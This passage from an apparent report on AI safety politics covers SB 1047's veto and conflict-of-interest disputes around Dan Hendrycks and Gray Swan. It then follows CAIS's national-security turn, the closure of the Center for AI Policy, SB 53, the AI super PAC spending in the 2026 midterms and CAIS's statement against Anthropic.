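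The bill's text of 3 July mostly supports Hendrycks on the audits. It required an "independent audit of compliance", and the auditor's report had to cover the developer's steps to comply, any failures and its internal controls. The first audit wasn't due until 2028. Pirate Wires corrected its original claim that the Frontier Model Division would designate the auditors. The claim was out of date because the July amendments had just removed the June version's provision for state accreditation.

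But Gorrell had a good point about the rest of the bill, which would have required developers to specify tests, use them to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, and put safeguards in place before release. Gray Swan was an obvious supplier of tests and safeguards, whoever did the auditing.

It is unclear how much money this would have brought in. Very few companies spend $100 million on training a model, and the largest have their own safety teams. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the required assessments broadly matched what these developers "already claim to implement", in which case the law would have created little new demand. But a start-up doesn't need many customers, and Gray Swan already had a contract with the British government, worth about £129,000, that Gorrell thought worth mentioning.

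There is little evidence that Hendrycks shaped the bill to enrich himself. A committee amendment added the compulsory audits four months after the bill was introduced. State accreditation, perhaps the most valuable thing the bill could have offered a well-connected safety firm, was dropped before Gray Swan launched. Hendrycks still had a conflict of interest, because he had a financial stake in a company that could gain from a law he was urging legislators to pass. Secrecy made the conflict worse, because unless Hendrycks told them, the legislators who heard him on 2 July had no easy way of knowing about the company.

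Goldman reports that Hendrycks then announced on X that he would divest from Gray Swan and continue as an unpaid adviser. Supporters took this as proof of his integrity. Astral Codex Ten at first wrote that he had given up about $20 million in equity, then explained in a footnote that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less. The $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down. Divesting was the right remedy, though it would have been more convincing if he had done it before the testimony instead of after the article.

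In November 2024, Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models, on terms similar to those of his xAI role. He told Goldman that he had no equity and was paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI.

It is unclear whether Politico covered the Gray Swan story. Goldman and Astral Codex Ten both cite Politico on other matters, but neither connects it with this dispute.

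### Politico's account of the veto

Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte covered the bill's defeat for Politico in "How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill". They wrote that the defeat underscored "the powerful forces arrayed against regulation that's seen as going too far", a conclusion reproduced in *Politico* (2024), a notice from the Center for AI Policy. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the center, told them that the bill would have spurred Congress to act and "could have bought us some time". Even in a story about the power of the bill's opponents, White and Korte described his group as having ties to effective altruism.

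Astral Codex Ten refers readers to Politico for more about SB 1047's wealthy opponents, and names the investor Ron Conway, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Garry Tan of Y Combinator. Conway, who reportedly lobbied against the bill, was close to Governor Newsom. He gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 and helped organise support from the technology industry.

The legislature's votes fit the view that the governor stopped the bill. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the members who voted for it. The Senate approved the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on together, according to Astral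 Codex Ten.

The opposition gained some ground over the summer. The number of senators voting against the bill rose from one to nine, even though Wiener had weakened it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and the bill received 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of the 54 needed there.

Opposition from fellow Democrats in Congress made a veto easier to defend. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who represent parts of Silicon Valley, also opposed it. KQED noted that Wiener was expected to run for Pelosi's seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter. Astral Codex Ten raised this rivalry as a possible motive for Pelosi's opposition, but it can't explain Lofgren's or Khanna's. All three had many constituents in the technology industry.

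Newsom (2024) gave quite different reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated 29 September. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would hold a large system to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not the system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

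Newsom's point about small models has some merit. The bill let the state update the computing power threshold, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million cost requirement. If developers learned to build dangerous models for less, the law wouldn't cover those models. But this was a strange reason to have no law at all. Supporters had set the threshold high to reassure people worried about start-ups, and few of the bill's opponents wanted stricter rules for small developers.

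His point about use was closer to what the industry had been arguing. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, told KQED that the state should regulate "concrete risks of actual applications" instead of hypothetical risks of the technology. Rules about applications work well for something like hiring software, where a known company uses a model for a known purpose, but they work badly against someone who wants help making a biological weapon, because that person won't follow them. In that case, the developer is the only party the state can realistically regulate in advance.

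Wiener thought the veto message contradicted itself. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he summed up Newsom's criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He added that he would have welcomed this advice while the bill could still be amended. The co-sponsors explained the defeat differently. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", much as White and Korte had. Calvin, speaking for the Action Fund, called the veto a dangerous gamble but didn't accuse anyone of buying it.

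Newsom's choice of advisers made the bill's supporters more suspicious. He asked Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, to lead a group that would propose new safeguards. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and that her own AI start-up had raised $230 million. But Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case, writing that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

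The donors' role is the hardest part of the political explanation to prove. Conway's help in 2021 shows that he had access to Newsom, but not that he changed the governor's mind. Semafor had reported in June, well before the final weeks of lobbying, that Newsom was warning against overregulating AI and that many people doubted he would sign. Newsom was probably inclined to veto the bill from the start, and the opposition of his party's leaders and donors gave him little reason to reconsider. The safety groups faced opponents with much older political connections in Sacramento, as Bordelon had reported they did in Washington that May.

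## The Action Fund, Hendrycks and the funding story after the veto, 2025 to 2026

Politico doesn't appear to have published an article mainly about CAIS or Hendrycks in 2025. In early June it reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had expanded their lobbying in Washington, according to *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy. That autumn, the White House and OpenAI again raised Bordelon's 2023 question about who was paying for the warnings of catastrophe. By then CAIS had changed how it presented its case.

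### A national security argument

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the word "safety" fell out of favor in Washington. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that in March the federal standards agency NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, and that in June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalled that Vance had also made the regulatory capture argument in Paris, suggesting that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

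In March 2025 Hendrycks published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI. The paper argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, is a matter of national security, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue also titled *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its main proposal is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country raced to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. That threat should deter governments from trying. The paper also proposes keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and making more chips in the United States.

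Hendrycks compared the plan to Cold War nuclear strategy on a podcast from The Washington Times (2025), a conservative newspaper. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear attack is obvious to everyone, while a government might not know how close a rival's AI project was to superintelligence and could strike too early or too late.

The argument suited a Republican Washington because it started from great-power rivalry, especially with China, and didn't require a new regulator or licences for AI companies. Hendrycks was already worried about a military arms race in 2023, so he probably changed his emphasis more than his views.

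The Center for AI Policy, the other safety group Politico had covered in February 2024, also adapted its model bill, rewriting it in April 2025 to be more "Republican-friendly", with a larger role for private auditors and a smaller one for government agencies.

Republicans were less united against AI regulation than Vance's speech suggested, and some were open to warnings about AI that had nothing to do with China. In June 2025 Senate Republicans tried to block state AI laws for ten years by making federal broadband money conditional on states' compliance. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of Trump's best-known allies in the House, refused to vote for "the development of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn also objected, and half of the 260 state legislators who asked Congress to drop the plan were Republicans. In July the Senate voted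 99 to 1 to remove the plan.

CAIS expanded its national security work in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2 June 2026) announced the Frontier Security Institute, a new Washington organisation to advise the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress on advanced AI. Isaac Harris, who runs it, spent 23 years in the Navy and later worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, is a former acting secretary of commerce, and its research director came from RAND. CAIS also created the post of president for Kim, who took charge of its research and strategy while Hendrycks remained executive director.

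Like the Horizon fellowship, the institute brings AI expertise to Washington, but CAIS did not name the institute's funders in the announcement.

### The Center for AI Policy closes

The Center for AI Policy had shut down by early June 2025, before it could benefit from its rewritten bill. That spring its director, Green-Lowe, had published an appeal saying that "traditional donors" had declined to keep funding it and that it would have to close within 30 days unless it found more money.

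Four volunteers with no political experience launched the group in June 2023, and it never had more than ten full-time employees. Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices and said that three offices had accepted the group's suggested changes to their bills, but none of those bills passed.

The center closed for lack of money only sixteen months after Politico reported on its billionaire funding. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rich network paid for whatever would advance its agenda in Congress.

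The network wasn't necessarily poor, though. Green-Lowe complained that donors who worried about AI were spending too much on research and too little on advocacy, which implies that they had money and chose to spend it elsewhere. He was raising funds and had an obvious reason to blame the donors' priorities instead of his own group's performance. But even if the center had performed poorly, its usual donors let it close when it was the group asking Congress most openly for strict, binding rules.

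Green-Lowe also believed that the press had lost its "unhealthy interest in our movement's funding sources", and he credited his group's patient work with journalists. The lack of Politico articles about CAIS in 2025 fits his account, but a simpler explanation is that the safety groups had lost in Sacramento and had few allies in the new administration, which made them less interesting to reporters who cover influence.

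### SB 53 and the return of the funding argument

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, tried again in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September. It requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require audits or ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk.

Two of SB 1047's co-sponsors, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The third sponsor was a newer group, the Secure AI Project. SB 53 was the safety campaigners' first big success in California, and the CAIS Action Fund, which critics had accused of writing SB 1047, was not a sponsor.

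In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting SB 53, according to AllMind's summary of the TechCrunch article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Zeff (2025) reported in the article itself that Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had each suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. OpenAI had also sent subpoenas to nonprofits that criticised its restructuring plans, alleging that they were coordinating with opponents such as Musk. Safety groups told TechCrunch that this was an attempt to intimidate critics.

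The capture charge is weak against SB 53, because the law mostly requires disclosure and applies to Anthropic but not to small start-ups. The charge about billionaires was stronger, since Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for much of the movement's early work, but it applied at least as well to the industry's side.

### The super PACs

In August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry launched the super PAC Leading the Future with $100 million, according to a CAIS newsletter issue described in Longterm Wiki's *AI safety newsletter on Big Tech backing super PAC*. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

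Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traced the group's staff and methods to the cryptocurrency industry's earlier campaign in Washington. The group's leaders were Zac Moffatt, a co-founder of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto, who had worked for Chuck Schumer and was also a spokesman for the main cryptocurrency super PAC. They presented the group as a "counterforce" to "a vast force out there" that wanted to slow AI down.

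They first targeted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator with his own AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that Bores and Wiener had announced campaigns for Congress in the same week of October 2025. Late that year, one of Leading the Future's affiliates spent $118,350 against Bores in one week.

The best-funded group on the other side was Public First Action, which Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded. It is a 501(c)(4) organisation like the CAIS Action Fund, but is tied to three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Anthropic gave it $20 million in early 2026, on the condition that the money not be used to "influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

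The table shows how much money the two groups had at different points. The June figures come from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, and the November figures come from Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026).

| Date | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Launched with $100 million | |
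| Early 2026 | | $20 million from Anthropic |
| End of June 2026 | $31.5 million in hand, after moving $20 million to affiliates | More than $80 million raised in total |
| November 2026 | More than $20 million unspent | Anthropic's total at $40 million |

By the end of June 2026, Public First Action said it had raised over 33 times what the CAIS Action Fund spent in 2024, including $20 million in ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had not added to its first gift by then, so other donors must have given more than $60 million. Transformer reported that Anthropic was the only publicly named donor. Outsiders therefore knew less about this campaign's funding than they had about CAIS's in 2023, when anyone could look up Open Philanthropy's grants.

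By 6 November, three days after the midterm elections, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million. In Gage's count, $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation. This reversed the pattern of 2023 and 2024, when companies had spent far more on lobbying than the safety groups. But the $44.4 million includes money from Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which drew on technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. These groups were mainly worried about who controls AI, and their spending should not be counted as effective altruism's. Companies still dominated lobbying. Public Citizen found that the number of federal lobbyists working on AI had grown by nearly 170% in three years and that most represented corporate interests.

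Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. Most of Public First's Democrats won, including Wiener, who took Pelosi's old seat, while most of its Republicans lost. The money's effect is hard to judge, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and many candidates would have won or lost without it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, were pleased with the results but cautious about this. They noted that 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a major factor in their vote, but more voters named other issues, such as the cost of living.

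Politico also reported on the money going to these new groups. Its 6 November article on the elections covered both sides, reported Anthropic's $40 million and quoted Carson's boast, "We showed our might." Bordelon still covered the subject as AI and Tech Influence Reporter. He spoke at POLITICO Pro's *The Fault Lines of AI Safety* (2026), a July briefing for paying subscribers. The invitation called "AI safety" a "political Rorschach test" that could mean guarding against extinction, protecting children and workers, or defending national security.

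### CAIS turns on Anthropic

Politico's early articles had linked safety campaigners to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, citing an investment and a marriage. By 2026 Anthropic was directly funding a large safety campaign. This made the link much stronger for Public First Action, but the claim of a link had become almost the opposite of the truth for CAIS.

In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in September 2026, Hendrycks (2026) attacked the influence of utilitarianism at AI companies. Utilitarians believe the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Hendrycks warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagined "a cosmos filled with blissful AIs" and might risk human extinction to create it. Many effective altruists hold or sympathize with utilitarian views, so he was treating a philosophy common among CAIS's early supporters as a danger to humanity.

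The disagreement was also about strategy. Some safety advocates want to persuade every developer to stop making models more capable. Others would rather keep the most responsible developer in front, which is a reason to help Anthropic.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS responded with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. CAIS also said that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February and had lobbied to weaken safety bills, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

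The unusual mixture of signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Tim Estes, who chairs a pro-AI group that had backed Republicans in the midterms, also signed. Constantin reported that CAIS organised the statement, but CAIS's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) said only that the center had "joined" the coalition.

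The signatories also accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", much as critics had accused the executives who signed CAIS's own 2023 statement. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic declined to support SB 1047 until Wiener weakened it, but it backed SB 53. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued publicly against the ban on state AI laws, which reportedly annoyed the White House. These positions fit a company that accepts some rules but wants a say in how strict they are, and people will disagree about whether that is self-serving.

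CAIS had ties to one of Anthropic's competitors. No Priors' *National Security Strategy and AI Evals on the Eve of Superintelligence* (2025) introduced Hendrycks in March 2025 as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI, and Kim, CAIS's president, had worked at both. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder whom Hendrycks had emailed in 2023, signed the statement. But Hendrycks had taken no equity in either company, and he said in 2026 that he no longer advised AI companies. Loyalty to xAI also wouldn't explain why people like Pinker and Pearl signed. Still, an attack on Anthropic's safety record just before its share sale could help its competitors, whatever the signatories intended.
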